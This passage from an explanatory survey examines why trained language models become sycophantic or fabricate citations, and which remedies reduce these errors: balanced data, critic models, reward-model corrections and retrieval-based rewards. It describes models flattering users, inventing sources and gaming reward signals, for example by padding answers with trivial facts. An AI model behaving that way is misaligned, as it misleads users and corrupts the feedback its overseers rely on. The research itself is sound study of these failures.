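| Models after any later training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

When asked for a long answer, with no mention of sources, the trained models produced fabrications about 45% of the time, so length explains only part of the increase. The low figures for base models are weak evidence of accuracy, because base models seldom cite anything. A fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, invented more citations when asked for them, as the trained models did.

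To test whether a careless grader would reward the final model's answers, Naboulsi built a simple preference model that saw only surface features, such as the number of citations and whether the author names looked plausible. It preferred the final model's answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, nearly all the pairs were ties, so the preference came from the citation count, and a scholarly appearance added almost nothing. The preference model was a stand-in for a reward model and had not been used to train these policies.

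Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven, because instruction-following alone would produce the same pattern. A model that has learned to follow instructions will supply two citations when asked for two, whether or not it has them. When fabrication increased is also evidence against the reward as the cause. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were 10 times higher after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times higher after preference training. On a log scale, about four fifths of that rise came before preference training.

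The absolute rates are uncertain. An LLM judge with web search checked the citations that databases couldn't confirm. Naboulsi reviewed citations that the system had called fabricated and agreed on only 78% of them. The system tended to err by calling real citations fabricated, so the true rates may be lower.

Naboulsi also trained a classifier on the internal activations of one 8-billion-parameter model. It scored 0.886 at separating that model's real citations from its fabricated ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This suggests that fabrication isn't only a matter of missing information, though it doesn't prove that the model itself could distinguish them.

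### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a public product is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' clicks helped to weaken the main reward signal. It also said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, an explanation that Shapira and colleagues cite as consistent with their theory.

Adding a new reward can make a model favour agreement even if the old reward doesn't change. In an invented example, the main reward scores a correction 1.0 above an agreeing answer, while a new reward based on clicks scores the agreeing answer 0.8 above the correction. If the main reward has all the weight, the policy learns to correct people. If the main reward has 40% of the weight and the clicks have 60%, the agreeing answer scores 0.08 higher overall (0.48 − 0.40), so training favours agreement.

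The episode is good evidence that later training can change sycophancy quickly, since the two versions of GPT-4o presumably shared most of their pretraining. It is weaker evidence about any single cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once. It also concerns feedback from users rather than hired raters. Chandna and colleagues, who stress this difference, accept that optimising for user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, but doubt that the reading experiment shows the same for raters' feedback.

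### How much comes from pretraining?

The rival explanation is that models are sycophantic before any reward affects them. People often write to others who share their views, so a model trained to predict text may predict replies that agree with the message before them. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of polite and cooperative answers. On this account, preference training starts with a sycophantic model and doesn't change it much.

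Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning and think that earlier training probably contributed. Yang and colleagues tested for sycophancy at each stage of training and found that nearly all of the final sycophancy was present by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Perez and colleagues reported that larger models tend to repeat a user's views more, but this alone says little about where sycophancy comes from, since a larger model may also be better at finding whatever the reward favours.

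The amplification formula has room for both explanations:

final odds of agreement = starting odds × effect of the reward.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning set a model's initial odds of agreeing with a false claim. A model that agrees with 60% of false claims before preference training and 62% afterwards is very sycophantic, but the reward has multiplied its odds of agreeing by only about 1.09.

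Sharma and colleagues point out that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have trained it out of Claude 2, but Claude 2 remained sycophantic. The formula partly supports this argument. With a gap of 0.41 in favour of correction and a pressure of 5, a policy that agreed 60% of the time would fall to 16%, but one that agreed 99% of the time would fall only to 93%. A policy that almost always agrees is as hard to change as one that almost always gets the facts right, so sycophancy that survives training doesn't prove that the reward favoured it.

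*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) offers another reason why sycophancy might survive. In its theory, a model can't distinguish approval from accuracy, and its agreeable answers produce feedback that confirms the confusion. Sycophancy can then be stable even if the developer changes the size of the rewards. The theory assumes this confusion, so it doesn't explain whether the confusion comes from pretraining or from the feedback.

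An experiment can separate the reward's effect from the starting policy's existing behaviour only by changing the reward and keeping that policy the same. Sharma and colleagues did this in their best-of-N test by giving the reward model a preface in which a user asks for truthful answers. The answers it selected were consistently less sycophantic than those it selected from the same 32 candidates without the preface. Pretraining can't explain the difference, because the candidates were identical.

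No comparison of this kind has measured how much a reward model adds during full training. The stage-by-stage studies come closest, and they suggest a usually modest addition. But the models tested by Yang and colleagues, and those in the citation study at their preference stage, learned directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Claude 2 was trained with a separate reward model, and two kinds of sycophancy increased during its training.

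## What reduces these errors, and at what cost?

The right remedy depends on the cause. Retraining or adjusting a reward model can remove much of its preference for simple cues, such as jargon or direct wording, with little loss of general accuracy. These methods have done poorly against sycophancy, because agreeing with the user is often correct. A reward model that lacks the facts needs outside evidence, such as retrieved documents or results from a program that tests the answer. Rewards based on such evidence have greatly reduced false claims, but they also make a policy answer "I don't know" more often, and for many questions no such evidence exists.

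### Making the user's opinion uninformative

A reward model learns to favour agreement when agreeing answers win more often than corrections do. One way to prevent this is to use training data in which the user is right in half of the examples and wrong in the other half, and the label always favours the accurate answer. Agreement then wins exactly half the time, so a network cannot lower its loss by detecting agreement alone. If users were right in 80% of the examples, a network that could detect only agreement would learn to add ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39, to the score of every agreeing answer.

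In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained Google's Flan-PaLM language models, not reward models, to judge claims correctly whether a user agreed or disagreed with them. They made the training data by turning labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, and adding an invented user's opinion of each claim. Training the smallest model took about 20 minutes on 64 chips.

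The main test used 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the extra training, every model except the smallest rejected nearly all the sums when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user gave one. Afterwards, the larger models rejected nearly all the sums in both cases. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, got worse and accepted every false sum.

Wei and colleagues think that the smallest model could not tell which claims in the training data were true. For each model, they had removed the claims it misjudged when shown no opinion, and a 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically without this step. Balanced data can therefore teach a model to rely on knowledge it already has, but cannot supply missing knowledge. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) also point out in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* that the training reduced sycophancy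 on survey questions about language technology but not on questions about philosophy or politics.

Balancing also discards evidence that a reward model could use. Suppose users are right 80% of the time on questions that the reward model cannot judge. Ranking answers that agree with the user higher would be correct 80% of the time, while ignoring the user's view would be correct only half the time. A developer has to decide whether protecting the users who are wrong is worth that loss of accuracy.

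Suitable examples are also scarce. In more than 80% of the comparisons in the Meta audit, either both answers wrongly agreed with the user or neither did. To get more, a developer would have to write corrections deliberately, and someone would have to know which claims are false.

### Helping raters find the faults

When raters miss errors, a language model can point them out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained "critic" models to describe problems in code written by other models. The critics caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", although most of those tasks did not involve code.

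People preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. This is weaker evidence than the bug counts, because a critique can be convincing but wrong. The critics also invented bugs, which could lead a rater to mark down correct work. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. A second model that checks the critiques, like the one DeepSeek uses for proofs, might remove some of the remaining invented bugs.

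AI assistance can make raters less accurate on the items where they most need help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studies fact-checking of single sentences, where people rate the sentences on which an AI system is less confident. The AI was significantly less accurate than the human raters on those sentences, so a rater who trusted its verdict would do worse. But its notes also contained search results and verified quotations from websites, which a rater can assess without accepting the verdict. This is a reason to show raters the evidence and perhaps hide the AI's conclusion.

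### Retraining on altered pairs

Better labels don't help much if the network still learns the wrong cue from them. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore added training pairs in which the answer with the cue is always the rejected one. They started with pairs from the Skywork-Reward data in which neither answer had a given cue, such as jargon. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add the cue, and the label still favoured the original winner. They then continued training the reward models on a mixture of these pairs and ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, which were included to keep the data from becoming too unusual.

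The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test items, down from 39.4%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But the results differed greatly between features.

| Added feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List structure | +4.7 |

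The method helped most where reward models favoured a feature much more than people did. People preferred lists about as often as the reward models did, so training the models to score lists lower moved them away from people's preferences. The reward models had also chosen sycophantic answers slightly less often than people had, and the new pairs made them choose such answers even less often. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe both results as overcorrection. With 100 test items per feature, a rise of 3.8 points is about four items for each reward model, so it may be partly chance.

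Using such pairs against sycophancy has a further problem. The agreeable answer loses in every altered pair, so the pairs train a reward model to penalise agreement in general rather than only agreement with false claims. A more suitable set would include matching pairs in which the user is right and the agreeing answer wins, as in the balanced data above.

### Retraining on matched steps

Process reward models accept too many wrong steps, partly because most steps in their training data are correct. Agrawal and colleagues designed a training method, PRISM, to correct this. The model learns by comparing a correct and an incorrect step that follow the same partial solution, instead of judging each step separately as right or wrong. Each pair has one of each, so the imbalance disappears. PRISM uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with the correct step in place of the chosen answer. The human labels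 in PRM800K yielded about 26,000 pairs. The team expanded these to about 220,000 by using later steps, placed too early, as incorrect steps, and then trained on easier pairs before harder ones.

The table shows what different parts of the method did to Qwen-PRM-7B on PRMBench.

| Further training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 95.4% |
| Ordinary loss, expanded data | 67.0% | 94.0% |
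| Comparison loss, human-labelled pairs only | 61.1% | 92.4% |
| Full PRISM | 47.1% | 87.3% |

After retraining, the grader was stricter but also better at telling right steps from wrong ones, and its balanced accuracy rose from 63% to 70%. About 86% of the test steps are correct, so the stricter grading lowered ordinary accuracy from about 86% to 82%. In every 1,000 steps, the retrained grader would catch about 31 more wrong ones but reject about 69 more correct ones.

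That exchange is worthwhile for best-of-N selection. If 20% of a policy's answers were right and the step rates held for whole answers, maximum accuracy would rise from about 26% to 32%, even with the extra rejections. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of up to 22% and 33% in guided decoding and best-of-N tests on maths and code.

Using the grader as a reward to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy gave more mixed results. Compared with training on the original grader, accuracy rose from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K's school maths problems and from 14.2% to 15.8% on the harder MATH-500, but fell from 5.0% to 4.0% on Olympiad problems and from 6.3% to 5.9% on another advanced set. Neither policy solved any AIME competition problems.

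PRISM may also leave the worst errors in place, because its training data excludes the wrong steps that the grader overrates most. The team discarded pairs in which the grader scored the wrong step higher than the correct one, since such comparisons are hard to learn from reliably.

### Removing a direction from the network

Some corrections work on a finished reward model, with no further training. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its internal activations, before it computes the score. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in this space that corresponds to an unwanted feature, and removed it. For hedging, the procedure was:

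1. Write each answer twice, once directly and once with "I'm not entirely sure" in front.
2. Run both versions through the reward model and record the activations at the end of each answer.
3. Subtract the average for the direct versions from the average for the hedged ones, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction p.
4. For any new answer with activations h, compute the score from h − α(p·h)p instead of h.

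The product p·h measures how strongly the feature is present in the activations. With α = 1, the correction removes it completely. If the last layer is a weighted sum with weights w, as it usually is, the score changes by −α(p·h)(w·p). So the method cancels any bonus or penalty the network attached to the feature.

The correction worked well for hedging. Every reward model then scored the direct wording higher when it had ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged wording higher when it had not. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

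The correction reduced bias both for and against long answers. The old DeBERTa model favoured them, and the correction cut the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. Newer models had overcorrected, and it reduced their penalty on long, correct solutions. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues tested whether the loss was under five points, which is a lenient standard because five points is also the gap between the five best models on the leaderboard. When they used the corrected scores to choose among 64 solutions to maths problems, accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so removing a clear bias may do little to improve the final answers.

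The strength of the correction also matters. In the test with explicit confidence labels, fully removing the direction raised the correlation between favoured confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B. For Skywork Llama 8B, which started with the best correlation, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, because the direction also carried information about whether the answer was right. Half-strength removal left that model's correlation unchanged.

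Shinoda and colleagues correct single neurons instead of a direction. They find neurons whose activity tracks length, bold type, exclamation marks, paragraph breaks or words copied from the prompt, and fix each one at its median value. This affects less than 2% of the network. They compare this method with two corrections for length alone. One subtracts a fixed amount from the reward per character, and the other estimates how reward depends on length and subtracts the estimate. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench for the reward model FsfairX.

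| Correction | Better answer has more formatting | Better answer is plainer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Estimated length effect | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| Neurons held at their medians | 89.0% | 49.0% |

The estimated correction roughly reversed the bias. The neuron method avoided this on this benchmark by changing very little, but it had more effect in training. When the team used a corrected 2-billion-parameter reward model to choose preference pairs for a Llama model, the Llama model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 41.9%, compared with 37.5% without the correction. The method also ranked the right answer about autumn leaves above the one with the invented hormone, but by only 0.06.

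### Why the same correction fails for sycophancy

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove a direction for agreement with the user, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other damage.

The hiker's question shows why, because an answer that repeats the hiker's suggestion matches it equally whether the suggestion is 108 °C or 92 °C. A direction that represents this match is the same in both cases, so removing it takes the same bonus from the wrong answer and the right one. The two answers differ only in whether they give the correct boiling point. The reward models' general penalty for hedging, by contrast, was mostly separate from their assessment of factual accuracy.

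The loss would be substantial, because users' correct suggestions often repair rankings that a reward model gets wrong by itself.

### Penalising agreement with false beliefs

A more selective approach is to subtract a penalty only when an answer agrees with a belief that is false. Shapira and colleagues derive the penalty from a modest requirement, that training must not make the policy agree with a false belief more often than it did before. Many policies meet this requirement. The team looks for the one closest to the policy that ordinary training would have produced, as measured by KL divergence, and proves that there is exactly one. Ordinary training produces it if the reward becomes

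corrected reward = reward − λ × A,

where A is 1 if the answer agrees with the false belief and 0 otherwise. The size of the penalty is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative.

Here m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over the agreeing answers that the starting policy would write, and m₀ is the same average over its other answers. If "108 °C" always scores 0.41 higher than "92 °C", the formula gives λ = 0.41, which cancels the gap. A policy that agreed 30% of the time before training still does so afterwards.

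The penalty also depends on how hard the developer optimises. In the earlier example, every agreeing answer scored 1, while 5% of corrections scored 3 and the rest scored 0. The formula gives a penalty of about 0.33 at an optimisation pressure of 1 and zero at a pressure of 2, because at the higher pressure the few corrections that score 3 already reduce agreement.

The adjustment is minimal in the sense that it changes only how agreeing answers score relative to corrections. Every agreeing answer to a prompt loses the same amount of reward, so the reward model's preferences among agreeing answers stay the same, as do its preferences among corrections. For example, a clear, well-written correction still outscores a muddled one by the original margin.

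However, the guarantee only prevents an increase. If supervised training has already produced a policy that agrees with 60% of false claims, the penalty holds it at 60%. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues propose one value for all prompts that contain false beliefs. That controls the average, but agreement could still rise on some prompts if it fell on others.

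Knowing when to apply the penalty is harder, because a developer needs to detect both whether the user holds a false belief and whether the answer endorses it. Agreement can be implicit. For example, an answer might tell a hiker to shorten the cooking time at altitude without stating the false belief that water boils hotter there. Training with the penalty also makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of agreement that the detector misses.

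Suppose a detector misses one in ten agreeing answers, and those answers keep their advantage of 0.41. If 30% of a policy's answers agree at the start, the penalty applies to 27% of its answers and misses 3%. At a pressure of 5, agreement rises to about 42%, compared with 77% without the penalty. At a pressure of 10, it reaches about 75%, and most of the agreeing answers are ones the detector misses.

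Papadatos and Freedman had tried a similar penalty two years earlier. They trained a probe, a small classifier on a reward model's activations, to score each answer for sycophancy. They then subtracted this score, scaled to vary about three quarters as much as the reward, from the reward. To test the method, they had a language model comment on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and used the reward to choose the best of up to 32 comments.

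Choosing from more comments made the chosen feedback depend more on the user's opinion under the original reward, but less with the penalty. This may not contradict the failure to remove agreement as a direction, because the poem test had no cases where agreeing was factually correct. It therefore could not have revealed the main drawback, which is discouraging correct agreement. Papadatos and Freedman also warn that probes can be brittle, and they did not train a policy against theirs. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their version in training either, so nobody yet knows how much helpfulness it would preserve.

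### Checking answers against documents

None of these methods lets a reward model determine whether an unfamiliar claim is true. A conservative reward model gives such claims low scores, and an ensemble of reward models can do the same when its members disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2024), for example, used the lowest of five scores. But these approaches also lower the scores of unfamiliar claims that are true, and only outside evidence can separate those from the false ones.

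Chen, Asai and colleagues built a reward from retrieved web pages in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025). For each training prompt, they searched the web in advance and stored up to ten relevant pages. During training, a search program selected the passages closest to the policy's answer, and a larger language model compared the whole answer with those passages. The reward was 1 if the larger model found no contradiction and 0 if it found any.

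The team trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with this reward and with two alternatives. One was an LLM judge's 0-to-10 rating of overall quality. The other was VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and measures how many the evidence supports. The last column shows the win rate on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares answers to everyday requests.

| Reward used in training | False claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval win rate |
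|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| LLM judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| No contradiction found (0 or 1) | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

Training on the judge's rating increased false claims in long answers. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1, because the score depended mostly on detail. Training on VeriScore reduced false claims but made the answers less useful. Policies learned to raise that score by adding irrelevant facts and trivially true general statements.

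The all-or-nothing reward avoided most of this loss. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. When the team instead had the same language model rate factual accuracy from 0 to 10, the policy learned to exploit that model's bias towards certain styles. Partial credit seems to have let the policy raise its reward by changing its style.

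### How much does abstaining cost?

On short questions, Chen and colleagues told the policy that it could answer "I don't know". The reward was 1 for doing so, the same as for a right answer. PopQA asks about facts, many of them obscure, and GPQA is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The paper's rates imply these results:

| Questions | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
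| PopQA, before training | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA, after training | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA, before training | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA, after training | 44% | 28% | 28% |

On PopQA, the policy gave up about one right answer for every 18 wrong ones it avoided. On GPQA, the ratio was about one to five. When the team required an answer to every question, accuracy on both sets was slightly higher than before training, so the policy had kept its knowledge and learned to abstain when it was unsure.

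Whether fewer errors are worth more refusals depends on the use. Someone asking about a drug dose would probably accept many refusals to avoid one wrong figure, while someone looking for ideas to check later might prefer a guess.

The reward also pushes the policy to write less. If each claim in an answer has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with 10 claims has a 60% chance of containing no errors, and one with 30 claims has only a 21% chance. When Chen and colleagues weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers. They also stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which partly explains why the losses in helpfulness were small, and another developer could see larger ones.

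A reward for avoiding contradictions also fails to penalise some unsupported claims. If no stored page mentions the Varnholt hut, nothing contradicts the claim that it lends out pressure cookers, and the answer receives the full reward. Requiring positive support for every claim would fix this, but it would also penalise true claims when the search failed to find support for them.

### Tests, reference answers and proofs

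In mathematics and programming, a developer can often replace judgement with a mechanical check. Each kind of check misses something different.

Running code against tests catches only errors that appear on the inputs tried. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on two easy tests led to programs that fooled human evaluators more often, so weak tests can encourage plausible errors, as a biased reward model can.

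Comparing a final answer with a reference answer does not require judging style or tone. But the comparison ignores the reasoning, so a policy can earn the reward with two mistakes that cancel out. The comparison can also reject a correct answer written in a different form from the reference.

A formal proof is the strictest of these checks. The policy writes its argument in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the ones before, so a fluent but invalid step cannot pass. The check applies only to the statement as written in that language, so someone still has to make sure the statement matches the original question.

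### When the answer key is wrong

Reference answers come from people or other models, and they contain more mistakes than their use as a standard suggests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. In three question sets drawn from public sources, only 4 of the 152 cases were real mistakes by the model. In the others, the question or its reference answer was faulty, or the grader had rejected a correct answer.

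One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same number. Such false negatives waste training but do not reward false answers. A wrong key does more damage, because the grader then rejects the right answer and rewards the policy for matching the error. The physicists judged 57 of the 300 questions sampled from these three sets to be faulty and removed them. They examined only the apparent failures, so they could have missed other faulty questions.

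Even a new, carefully made answer key can need repairs. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from experts in theoretical physics. They converted every answer to numbers to avoid needing an LLM judge, which they considered another source of error. After the final runs, they found that two questions did not fully specify which conventions to use, so they widened the key to accept the AI agents' choices. They warn that other ambiguities may remain.

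Errors in the answer key matter more as the policy improves. Suppose the key is right 95% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the policy's. If the policy is right on half of the questions, the key is wrong on only about 5% of the questions that exactly one of them gets right. If the policy is right 98% of the time, as the best agent was in Chandra and colleagues' test, the key is wrong on about 72% of those questions. At that point, training the policy to match the key would mostly teach it the key's errors.

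Many questions have no answer key. No program can check whether a user should confront a landlord, or whether a research plan is promising, so the reward has to come from people or from a model that imitates their judgement. More judges do not necessarily help. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which uses several evaluators to grade answers to 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and physics, warns that the evaluators may share errors and that their agreement does not show how often they are wrong. It recommends formal proofs, working constructions, repeated calculations and a fresh search of the literature as further support. Few checks of this kind are possible for the landlord question, apart from looking up the law.
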